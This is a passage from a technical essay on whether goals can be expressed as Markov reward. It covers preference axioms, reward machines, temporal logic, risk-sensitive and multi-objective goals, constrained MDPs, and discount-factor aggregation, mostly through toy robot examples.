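The weakest condition is memorylessness, which says that L ≿ M exactly when t·L ≿ t·M, so a shared past never affects a comparison. It gives u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where τ is the rest of the sequence and the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. The middle condition, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. The strongest, path-obliviousness, says that only the start and end states matter, so utility is φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state. Path-obliviousness fits tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics or diving, where the whole performance counts.

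Bowling and colleagues show that their fifth axiom covers the first two conditions. It is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) = 1 throughout, and to memorylessness if γ(t) may exceed 1. The second equivalence requires γ(t) > 0, because a discount of 0 makes all continuations equally good, which memorylessness forbids when they differ in value. Their theorem is also more general. It uses histories of observations, which need not reveal the full state of the environment, and it covers average reward and goals held by an outside designer.

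Engineers usually use a single constant discount, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one will suffice. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* notes that all three results represent preferences with a discount that depends on the transition. The discount is constant only if the same γ satisfies the fifth axiom at every transition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming (2025)* introduces an axiom of this stricter kind. A person's preferences can therefore satisfy all five axioms and still not be expressible as the standard return with a constant γ.

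### What a reward of 7 means

Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7, or a sequence of rewards such as 2, −1, 0, 4, has no meaning by itself. They compare rewards to words and preferences to what the words refer to. Two reward functions that rank everything in the same way express the same preferences, even if their numbers differ. If one agent has a return of 7 and another has a return of 3, nobody can tell from those numbers alone which agent is closer to its goal.

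The theorem shows that once γ is fixed and the empty history has a utility of 0, the reward is unique except for multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences. If a designer adds 3 to each of the delivery robot's rewards, the short route brings 2, 2 and 13, for a return of 14.33. The long route now returns about 15.41, and wandering for ever returns 20, so the robot does best by never arriving. This happens because the 3 is added at every step, which favours longer histories.

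A designer can therefore start from either rewards or preferences. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly started from rewards, because they are convenient to compute with, and accepted whatever preferences follow. Starting from preferences lets the designer check whether the reward matches what they intended, though Abel and Ho note that researchers taking this approach have so far paid little attention to how hard preferences are to describe or compute with.

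### Do irrational people refute the hypothesis?

People regularly break these axioms. Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists documented many cases in which human judgements depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, when the hundredth day comes, takes the $100 instead of waiting one more day. If both choices express a single goal, then adding 100 days of waiting to both options reverses the preference, which the fifth axiom doesn't allow. Pitis cites a review which concluded that the standard model of discounted utility has "little empirical support" as a description of human behaviour. If people's goals violate the axioms, then not all goals can be written as a Markov reward.

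Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A person who wants to save money may still spend it on impulse, which is a failure to achieve the goal, not a flaw in the goal. Pitis similarly regards violations as the necessary result of limited reasoning ability.

Some apparent violations may also come from misreading what people are comparing. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories (2024)* studies choices between unfinished histories, and models a person as counting both the reward so far and the value of the state where the history stops. Suppose one robot has accumulated a reward of −2 getting within a step of the customer's door, and another has stood in the depot with a reward of 0. The second has more reward so far, but almost anyone would choose the first because they expect it to make the delivery. That choice reflects a belief about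 what happens next and is compatible with an ordinary reward.

The reply works best for designers, because a person with inconsistent habits can still choose a consistent goal for a machine. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, advises designers to learn what the five axioms require, so that they know what they may be giving up when they write down a reward.

The reply is weaker as a defence of the claim that all goals fit. Bowling and colleagues say openly that they presume all goals can be rationally expressed, which is the point in dispute. If behaviour doesn't count as evidence about goals, it is also hard to see what could count against the presumption. An observer who sees someone take the $100 can explain it either as a mistake in pursuing a consistent goal or as the successful pursuit of an inconsistent one. Pitis himself warns that, without strong assumptions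 about the structure of preferences, past experience reveals little about future behaviour.

Some violations of independence don't look like mistakes. In a standard example from decision theory, a parent has one concert ticket and two children, Ann and Ben. The parent is indifferent between giving the ticket to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than do either. Independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving the ticket to Ben, because it only mixes that outcome with an equally good one. Most parents would still prefer the toss after hearing this, and they don't seem confused.

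An agent might still be able to learn to act on such preferences, even if they are reasonable and no expected reward can express them. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies (2023)* proves that, for tasks of limited length, some rankings that violate the axioms for an expected reward still have a best policy.

A defender of the hypothesis can try to keep the independence axiom by describing the parent's outcomes more fully. If the agent observes the toss, the toss is part of the history, so "a toss, then Ann gets the ticket" is a different outcome from "Ann gets the ticket". The parent can then prefer the first without violating any of the four original axioms, but the fifth axiom becomes the problem. A Markov reward for tossing the coin also rewards a parent who tosses it and then gives the ticket to Ben whatever the result. If only parents who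 obey the toss are to be rewarded, the reward for handing over the ticket must depend on how the coin fell. A Markov reward can do that only if the latest observation still includes the result.

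## What happens when a goal depends on the past, on risk or on how time is divided?

Suppose a robot can press a button or wait at each step, and should press the button exactly once. On the last step, pressing is better if the robot hasn't pressed yet, and waiting is better if it has. A Markov reward based only on the latest action must assign one number, x, to pressing and another, y, to waiting. The first case requires x > y and the second requires y > x, so no pair of numbers works. The goal violates the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, under which an earlier event can weaken a later preference but can't reverse it.

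One bit of memory fixes this. Suppose a lamp lights up at the first press and stays lit. The reward is 1 for pressing while the lamp is dark, −1 for pressing while it is lit, and 0 for waiting. Without discounting, every history with exactly one press totals 1 and every other history totals 0 or less. The robot needs to see the lamp too, because otherwise it couldn't act differently depending on whether the button had already been pressed.

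With γ = 0.9, the robot still does best by pressing once, immediately. But two presses in a row return 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, slightly more than the 0.098 from a single press delayed by 22 steps. The reward makes the right policy optimal but ranks some of the others wrongly.

### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues studied how far such failures extend in finite environments with a fixed discount. The designer states a task as a ranking of policies, a ranking of trajectories, or a set of acceptable policies. In the last case, the reward must make the acceptable policies equally good and better than all others. A designer can use a ranking of trajectories, for instance, to ask a robot to reach its destination safely within thirty steps, or at least a halfway point within twenty. Naming only the best policy would not show that a robot that fails by walking into a fire is worse than one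 that fails by never moving.

They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One counterexample depends on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, which Bowling and colleagues don't count as part of a goal. The other is more interesting. Imagine a robot that passes through two rooms in turn and leaves a red or a blue leaflet in each. The designer accepts both of the policies that leave different colours. A Markov reward pays for each leaflet separately, so the values of the four policies must satisfy

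V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If both acceptable policies have the value v, the other two also average v, so they can't both be worse. The same problem arises with the instruction to cross a grid in a single direction, no matter which.

Bowling and colleagues call this an entailment failure, because the value of some policies fixes the value of others, and they trace it to their fifth axiom. The designer prefers blue to red after a red leaflet and red to blue after a blue one, but the axiom allows only one of these orders. As with the button, she can repair the goal by adding the missing fact, the colour of the first leaflet, to the state.

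Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For each policy, it computes ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in the unknown rewards, so the designer's demands become linear equations and inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently. The algorithm finds the reward that gives the largest margin between acceptable and unacceptable policies, and if that margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

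The algorithm only has to check the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but if only one is acceptable, the algorithm has to check only 8. This is enough because one can turn any policy into the best one by improving its action in one state at a time, and a series of these changes that leads from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through one of the checked policies.

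The designer must know the environment exactly to use this method. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both. In their example, an action that keeps the agent where it is in one environment moves it away in the other, so the task requires the agent to end up in a different place in each. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the designer can reward actions, a reward of 1 for each correct action works in both of these environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that there are other examples where no reward of this kind would work in both environments either.

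The experiments used 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies could differ in value and only had to beat every policy outside the set. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't confined to contrived cases, but the experiments don't measure how often a real designer would meet one, since people don't choose their goals at random.

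Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had designed. They used a four-by-three grid containing a goal and a fire, where the agent had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned one of them from the designed reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy ended slightly further from the acceptable ones, because that reward favours somewhat different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage, though, because the designer had already worked out the right policies.

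### Reward machines

Most tasks need more memory than a single on/off lamp provides. A reward machine tracks the agent's progress with a small diagram of nodes and arrows. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of a miner on a grid who must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and then take it to a market. Gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum 1.1. Stepping on a trap ends the attempt with no reward.

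The machine for this task has five nodes: start, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and finished. At each step a labelling function reports any relevant event, such as reaching the market. The machine follows the arrow for that event from its current node and gives out the reward written on the arrow. A successful run looks like this:

| Event | Node afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| finds equipment | equipped | 0 |
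| finds platinum | carrying platinum | 0 |
| reaches market | finished | 1.1 |

If the miner finds platinum before the equipment, the machine stays at its start node, and a visit to the market then earns nothing. The reward for entering the market therefore depends on the past, but it depends only on the present once the agent's state includes the node. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, write the combined step as

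u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), reward = δᵣ(u, L(s′))

where u is the current node, L(s′) is the label of the new state, and δᵤ and δᵣ stand for the arrows and the rewards on them. A grid of 40 squares with five nodes has 200 combined states. By comparison, there are over a million ways to choose ten moves in four directions.

An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster. After each step, it can update its value estimates for every node, as if it had been at each of them. A miner who walks from the platinum to the market without any equipment earns nothing, but still learns what the walk would have been worth if the miner had been carrying platinum.

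If nobody supplies the machine, the agent has to infer it from its rewards, and noise makes this difficult. When market prices fluctuate, the same run might earn a reward of 0.95 one day and 1 the next. An ordinary machine either can't fit both or needs extra nodes to explain the noise. Corazza and colleagues put a probability distribution on each arrow instead of a number. They prove that only the averages affect which policy is best, so the agent needs to recover only those. Their method requires a known bound on the noise and assumes that the noise doesn't hide the difference between two rewards with different averages. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise.

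Shehab and colleagues infer a machine without seeing any rewards or labels. If an expert acts differently in the same place after two different pasts, those pasts must lead to different nodes. A solver then searches for a machine and a set of labels that satisfy all these constraints. Shehab and colleagues prove that pasts of up to |S|u² steps are enough, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of nodes the machine could have. That comes to 1,000 steps for the 40 squares and five nodes above. The resulting machine explains the expert's behaviour in that environment, but other machines may explain it equally well.

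A reward machine has finitely many nodes, so it can't count without limit. It can use 22 nodes to reward exactly 20 presses of a button, with one node for each count from 0 to 20 and one for any higher count. But it can't reward pressing the button as many times as a bell has rung if the bell may ring any number of times. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, avoid this limit by using a language that engineers use to check software while it runs. The language can store variables, so a task may require a robot that has moved some distance north to move the same distance south. However, the number of combined states may then be infinite.

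An earlier system built on the same language hid the monitor's memory from the agent, so the rewards looked random, as they would to the robot at the button if it couldn't see its lamp. Donnelly and colleagues give the agent that memory and report that it learns history-dependent tasks more effectively.

### Goals in temporal logic

Designers can also write goals as formulas. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as F, "at some time from now on", and G, "at all times from now on", to ordinary logic. The miner's task with platinum becomes

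F(equipment ∧ F(platinum ∧ F market)) ∧ G ¬trap

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Abel and Ho list temporal logic among the goal languages that can express more than Markov reward while still allowing dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

Software can translate a formula about runs of limited length into a finite machine. Endless runs are harder because a finite history may not settle whether the agent has succeeded. A robot that has avoided traps so far could still step on one later. Donnelly and colleagues' monitor therefore has four verdicts: true, false, currently true and currently false. The last two mean that a later event could change the answer.

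A formula is either satisfied or not, no matter how soon, whereas a discounted reward for success shrinks the later success comes. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of succeeding immediately, and another has a 90% chance but takes ten steps longer. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula chooses the slower plan. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.6 for the quick plan and 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.31 for the slow one, so an agent that maximises discounted reward chooses the quick plan. Adding memory to the state doesn't remove this difference, because it comes from the discount.

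### Risk

Some designers care about how much the return varies as well as its average. One way to express this is to score a policy by

mean − λ × variance

where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of variation. Bowling and colleagues discuss a small case. Chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the two draws are equally likely and there is no discounting.

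An agent that always chooses 1 ends with a total of 1 or 2. The total has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so the agent scores 1.5 − 0.25λ. An agent that cancels the draw, choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, always ends with a total of 1 and scores 1. Cancelling is better when λ is greater than 2. At λ = 4, for example, always choosing 1 scores 0.5.

To cancel the draw, the agent has to remember it. Bowling and colleagues conclude that this goal breaks their fifth axiom and that extra state overcomes the problem. They are right about the best policy. With λ = 4 and the draw in the agent's state, the designer can pay, at the end, a reward of

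T − 4(T − 1)²

where T is the total the agent received. This is 1 when T is 1, −2 when T is 2, and −4 when T is 0, so an agent that maximises it cancels the draw.

But this reward doesn't rank everything correctly. It puts a guaranteed total of 2 below a guaranteed total of 1, while the designer's own score puts 2 above 1, since neither has any variance. No other reward can get the whole ranking right, because any reward, however much history it depends on, produces preferences that satisfy independence, and the designer's score violates it. She prefers a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 1. But if a coin toss decides whether she gets the option she chose or a guaranteed 1, the first option becomes an even chance of 2 or 1, which scores 0.5, while the second is still a guaranteed 1, which scores 1, so her preference reverses.

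A defender of the reward hypothesis might argue that the goal is unreasonable. The toss between 2 and 1 never gives the agent less than a certain 1 would, so it is strange to reject it merely because its result varies. An agent can also avoid risk without violating independence. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total prefers the first, because √5 ≈ 2.24 and ½√11 ≈ 1.66.

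Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't generally produce this kind of caution. Such a reward can reproduce the original return multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, but no other increasing function of it. The square root, for example, makes the value of each reward depend on how much the agent already has, because going from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the root of the total, but going from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. If the state includes the running total, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in the total's square root.

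The theorem holds the discount factor fixed, and one form of caution escapes it if the discount may vary. Economists often model risk aversion with the utility 1 − e^(−αG), where G is an undiscounted total and α > 0. After a reward r, the utility of the whole is

1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)(1 − e^(−αG))

This is a Markov reward of 1 − e^(−αr) followed by a discount of e^(−αr). If r is never negative, the discount lies between 0 and 1, so the goal satisfies all five axioms without any memory.

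### Keeping a running total

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Ávila Pires and colleagues, develops a general method for goals that depend on how returns are distributed. It adds a number called the stock to the agent's state. The stock starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and after each reward it becomes

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

If the designer of the game with the draw wants a total of 1, the stock starts at c₀ = −1, and the agent's task is to bring it to 0. Without discounting, the stock is −1 after a draw of 0 and 0 after a draw of 1. With γ = 0.9, the stock after a draw of 0 is −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11, because the agent now needs a reward of 1.11 to add a discounted value of 1. Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as the remaining rewards.

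For each pair of state and stock, the method works out the whole distribution of returns as well as the average. It can optimise expected utilities such as the square root, keep several quantities near a target, and optimise conditional value-at-risk, which is the average return in, say, the worst 5% of runs. Optimising conditional value-at-risk requires a suitable choice of c₀. Even with the stock, ordinary dynamic programming can't optimise some of the objectives that this method can. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could reach various final scores in the video game Pong, with the stock specifying which one.

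### Dividing time between two states

A designer may want a patrol robot to spend half its time in the north hall and half in the south. Let p be the share of time that it spends in the north. If each step earns a in the north hall and b in the south, its average reward is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

This is a straight line in p. If a is larger, the robot does best by always staying in the north, and if b is larger, by always staying in the south. If a and b are equal, all policies do equally well. No choice of a and b therefore makes p = ½ the single best option. Rewarding each crossing between the halls would make the robot alternate at every step and so divide its time equally, but a robot that crossed once an hour would divide its time just as well and earn almost no reward.

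Zahavy, O'Donoghue, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study such goals in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. The goals are convex functions of how a policy divides its time, which the agent has to minimise. For the patrol robot, one such function is (p − ½)². Their solution changes the reward as the agent learns. It relies on the fact that a convex function is the maximum of its tangent lines:

(p − ½)² = max over w of [w(p − ½) − w²/4]

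For any fixed w, the expression in brackets is linear in p, so minimising it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step in the north hall gives a reward of −w. The method treats the full problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy to minimise the expression and the other chooses w to maximise it. If the robot has spent 70% of its time in the north so far, the best w is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so steps in the north are penalised and the robot learns to go south. As the average share approaches one half, w approaches 0. The policy in any one round may still be extreme, but the average over rounds solves the problem.

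The robot receives a single number at every step, as the reward hypothesis requires, but that number depends on what the robot did in earlier rounds. No fixed reward expresses the goal, and the designer first has to state the goal as a convex function.

Whether memory would help depends on what "half the time" means. In this formulation, p is an average over possible runs. A robot that tosses a coin on its first day and then stays in one hall forever meets the goal perfectly, even though staying in the north and staying in the south are equally bad. Like the parent who prefers tossing a coin for a concert ticket, the designer then violates independence, and memory can't fix that. If she instead wants the time divided equally within every run, she can judge the robot by its history and base the reward on a count of the steps in each hall. A finite reward machine could keep that count for a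 patrol of fixed length but not for one that never ends.

### Goals about what remains possible

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward typically can't express modal goals, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Suppose a robot walks through a door and never comes back. In one building the door stays open behind it, and in another it locks silently. The robot meets the goal only in the first building, but its history is the same in both. Any reward computed from that history is therefore the same too, even if it uses the whole history.

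If the designer knows the building, she can work out in advance which rooms have no way back and use an ordinary Markov reward that penalises the robot for entering them. The difficulty arises when she has to write one reward for buildings she hasn't seen, which is when an instruction like this would be most useful.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training rarely finds the best one. Identifying only the best policy is easier, since if that policy always takes the same action in the same state, rewarding those actions is enough. Under the stricter standard, they show that a single Markov reward can express a goal that combines several rewards only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of them.

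### Which failures memory repairs

Memory is enough when the designer wants the highest average utility over finished histories, provided that the agent and whoever computes the reward remember the parts of the history that affect utility. Goals that concern the spread of outcomes across runs, or facts that the history doesn't contain, need more than memory.

No other way of writing goals avoids all of these limits. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms by the rankings of policies each could express. They found that reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express some task that the other two can't. They also found no formalism that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

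| Goal | Does memory repair it? |
|---|---|
| Press a button exactly once | Yes, with one bit |
| Leave different leaflets in two rooms | Yes, with the first colour |
| Find equipment, then ore, then the market | Yes, with a reward machine |
| Maximise the expected square root of the total | Yes, with the running total |
| Divide each run equally between two halls | Yes, with a count that may grow without limit |
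| Maximise mean minus λ times variance | For the best policy, but not for the whole ranking |
| Divide time equally on average across runs | No |
| Turn left in a room the robot never enters | No |
| Stay able to return, in an unknown building | No, unless the robot can observe whether the way back is open |

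## Is one number enough when aims conflict?

Most designers want several things at once. A bioreactor manager wants a high production rate and a pure product, and a taxi company wants safe, punctual journeys that use little energy. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent with such aims should receive a vector reward, which is a list with one number for each aim. In answering the reward-is-enough hypothesis, they object to scalarisation, which means turning that list into a single number, but not to reward maximisation itself.

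### Weighted sums

Designers usually scalarise by multiplying the total for each aim by a weight and adding the results. Suppose three policies earn totals of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims, and the designer gives the first aim a weight of w and the second 1 − w. The policies then score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two scores at least 5, so the third policy never scores highest, although it is the only one that earns anything on both aims.

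Vamplew and colleagues describe this limit in terms of the Pareto front. A policy is on the front if every alternative that does better on one aim does worse on another. Where the front bends inwards, as it does at (4, 4), optimizing a weighted sum does not select the policies there.

The best reply is that a designer who cares about averages shouldn't want the third policy. A robot could toss a coin before each episode and follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails. It would average (5, 5), which is better than the third policy on both aims. If every episode has to be balanced, the coin toss doesn't help. But the designer can then give a single reward at the end of each episode, equal to the smaller of the two totals. The third policy scores 4 on this reward, while the other two and the coin toss score 0. The agent only has to keep both running totals in its state.

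This reply fails if the designer judges a policy by the smaller of its two averages. The coin toss then scores 5, while each of the policies it mixes scores 0. No reward can rank a mixture above every policy in it, so the designer is in the same position as the parent with one concert ticket. Skalse and Abate's theorem that a Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum applies here.

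The designer also has to know the trade-off before training starts. A reward equal to the smaller total favours (4, 4) over (6, 3). Multiplying the totals is another reasonable way to reward balance, but it favours (6, 3), by 18 to 16. The designer may not know which policy she prefers until she has seen which totals are possible.

### When the trade-off changes

Vamplew and colleagues think a vector reward helps most when the trade-off is unknown or likely to change. Suppose two aims have weights 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that earns (4, 4) scores 4, and so does one that earns (3, 13). If the weights are later swapped, the first still scores 4 but the second scores 12. An agent that recorded only the weighted score cannot tell the policies apart and must learn again, while an agent that recorded both totals can switch to the second policy immediately. In multi-policy learning, an agent follows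 the best policy for its present goal while it learns policies for goals it might have later.

A defender of scalar reward can accept all of this. The reward hypothesis restricts the goal to one number, but the agent can still observe and predict other quantities. It can observe the two scores and the current weights, learn to predict each score separately, and still maximise their weighted sum. But in practice, this agent is very close to the one Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

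One argument for vector reward is that it is more general, because a single number is a list of length one. This is true of the signal, but the designer still needs a rule for ranking lists, for example to decide whether (10, 0) is better than (4, 4). If her rule satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, it amounts to maximising the expected value of a single number. Whether one number is enough therefore depends on the cases where a reasonable rule breaks an axiom.

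### When one aim always comes first

Vamplew and colleagues' main example of such a rule is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by the first aim and uses the second only to break ties. A designer might want her robot to avoid crashes above all and, after that, to deliver as many parcels as it can.

This goal violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between delivering ten parcels safely and crashing is exactly as good as delivering five safely. The gamble is worse if it carries any risk of a crash and better if it carries none. Bowling and colleagues note that the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to utilities with several dimensions.

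In any one finite environment, a large enough penalty for crashing still makes the right policy best. Suppose a careful route has a 0.10% chance of a crash and delivers 50 parcels, while a fast route has a 0.11% chance and delivers 60. With a reward of 1 per parcel, the penalty must exceed 10/0.0001 = 100,000 for the careful route to have the higher expected reward. If the difference in risk were ten times smaller, the penalty would have to be ten times larger. No single penalty works in every environment, so the designer needs to know roughly how small the differences in risk can get.

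Also, few designers are likely to want a strict priority. Exact ties in risk are rare outside small examples, so the number of parcels would almost never affect the decision. If driving always carries some risk, a strict priority would keep the robot in the depot. A designer who wants any parcels delivered must accept some risk, and she more likely wants to deliver as many as possible while keeping the risk below a limit.

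### Limits on an average

A constrained MDP expresses goals of that kind. It has several reward functions, and the agent maximises the expected return from one of them while keeping the expected return from each of the others above a limit.

Suppose the first score is the number of parcels a robot delivers in a day, and the second is the energy left over from its daily budget. The leftover energy must average at least 0. The designer prefers (4, 0) to (10, −1), because the second option breaks the limit. Suppose also that half of all days are holidays, on which the robot scores (0, 1) whichever option she picked. The options then average (2, 0.5) and (5, 0). Both meet the limit, so her preference reverses to the second option, which delivers more parcels.

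This reversal violates the independence axiom because the holidays are the same under both options. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal in an environment with two actions and conclude that constrained MDPs don't always fit their definition of a goal.

Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example of how the limit affects behaviour. A robot starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. If it starts on the right, it earns 1 on both rewards. If it starts on the left, it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move and earn 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second. The limit is that the second reward must average at least 0.

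If the robot starts on the left 80% of the time, always moving gives it −0.6 on the second reward, which breaks the limit. Never moving gives it only 0.2 on the first. It does best by moving a quarter of the time, which gives 0.4 on the first reward and exactly 0 on the second. If it started on the left only 60% of the time, it should move two thirds of the time. So even when the robot knows it is on the left, how often it should move depends on the chance that it could have started on the right.

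The obvious way to scalarise this problem is to add λ times the second reward to the first. Moving then earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The robot always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every policy ties, so even the correct weight doesn't single out the correct policy. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it does.

Szepesvári proposes changing λ throughout learning, raising it while the robot breaks the limit and lowering it otherwise. He argues that λ has to adapt faster than the policy. He found that nearly all papers using two speeds do the reverse, and in his simulation of an even simpler problem, this made the policy swing between its extremes. Zahavy and colleagues' method of changing the reward during learning also covers constrained problems. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with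 constraints, but that single-reward methods remain useful as part of the solution.

The reversal could count against either the constraint or the axiom, depending on what the second score measures. If the robot can save energy on a holiday and use it the next day, the designer has good reason to treat working days differently when there are holidays. But then the outcome she cares about is a whole month, and she can state the goal without violating independence by rewarding the month's parcels and penalising any month that exceeds its energy budget. The agent then needs to keep a running total, as it did for many of the goals that depend on the past.

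If the second score measures safety for pedestrians, the axiom seems right and the constraint wrong. Harming nobody on a holiday doesn't justify a robot driving dangerously the next day. The designer would do better to limit the risk on each day, or decide how much each injury counts.

In other cases, the average itself is the goal. A regulator might require a company's vehicles to stay below a certain average accident rate, without regard to how the company achieves this. The company must meet the rule as written, so a constrained MDP describes its problem more accurately than a fixed reward does.

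### What extra dimensions add

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, studied how much more a designer can express with several rewards and a minimum expected return for each. A policy is acceptable if it meets every minimum. No single Markov reward works in the example of the robot that should leave leaflets of different colours in two rooms. With two rewards, the designer can give (0, 0) for a red leaflet and (1, −1) for a blue one, and require totals of at least 1 and at least −1. Two red leaflets total (0, 0) and miss the first minimum, two blue ones total (2, −2) and miss the second, and one of each totals (1, −1) and meets both.

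Miura proved exactly when this is possible, representing each policy by the list of discounted action counts that Abel and colleagues' algorithm also uses. Suitable rewards and limits exist if and only if no unacceptable policy's list is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' lists. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. If none of the policies involves chance, the condition always holds, provided that the designer treats policies with identical lists alike. A single reward with a single limit is enough only if no weighted average of the acceptable lists equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones, and the leaflet task does not meet this condition.

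The method can fail when policies involve chance. A robot that tosses a coin in each room leaves one blue leaflet on average, so it meets both limits, but its leaflets match half the time. Adding the first leaflet's colour to the state avoids this problem and needs only one reward. The two rewards in the example are the number of blue leaflets and its negative, so the benefit comes more from having two limits than from having two separate aims. Miura acknowledges that sets of acceptable policies like this one can violate independence, and Bowling and colleagues note that, in general, the extra expressive power requires giving up at least one axiom.

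### Evidence from animals and people

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals also seek food, water, company and relief from pain. Even salt intake depends on several separate signals, from sources ranging from taste receptors to detectors of salt in the blood. Vamplew and colleagues find no plausible candidate for a single reward signal in the brain. Dopamine seems to track the difference between expected and actual reward. A region at the front of the brain may represent values on something like a common scale, but the weights change, so that food counts for more when the animal is hungry.

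Reward can be a single number even if the exchange rate between aims changes, because the number can depend on the animal's state. A meal might bring a reward of 5 to a hungry animal and 1 to a full one. Separate systems in the brain are evidence of how an animal works out what to do, and one number might still describe what it prefers overall. But if any pattern of signals is compatible with some single number, biologists learn very little from the claim that animals maximise reward.

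Vamplew and colleagues make a similar argument about mental abilities. They accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but they think social intelligence and the full complexity of human language come from weighing several aims. For example, a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing that person's trust. Defenders of a single reward can answer that trust makes later persuasion easier, so an agent with one long-term reward would have a reason to protect that trust.

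Every ordinary game with finitely many strategies has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but a game with vector payoffs may have none. An equilibrium is again guaranteed if each player converts the payoffs from each round into one number before averaging. The same distinction separates rewarding the smaller total in each episode, which converts before averaging, from judging a policy by the smaller of its averages, which averages first.

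Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. The difference in urgency doesn't prove this, because an injury may get worse faster than hunger does. But combining two aims is a real problem if their future rewards are discounted at different rates.

### Aims with different discount factors

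Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives these values:

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Sum |
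|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and decides to play again. So it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding the returns, even though that step looks like the mistake. Suppose that the preferences for each aim and the overall preferences all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that two options are equally good overall whenever they are equally good for every aim. Then the overall value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

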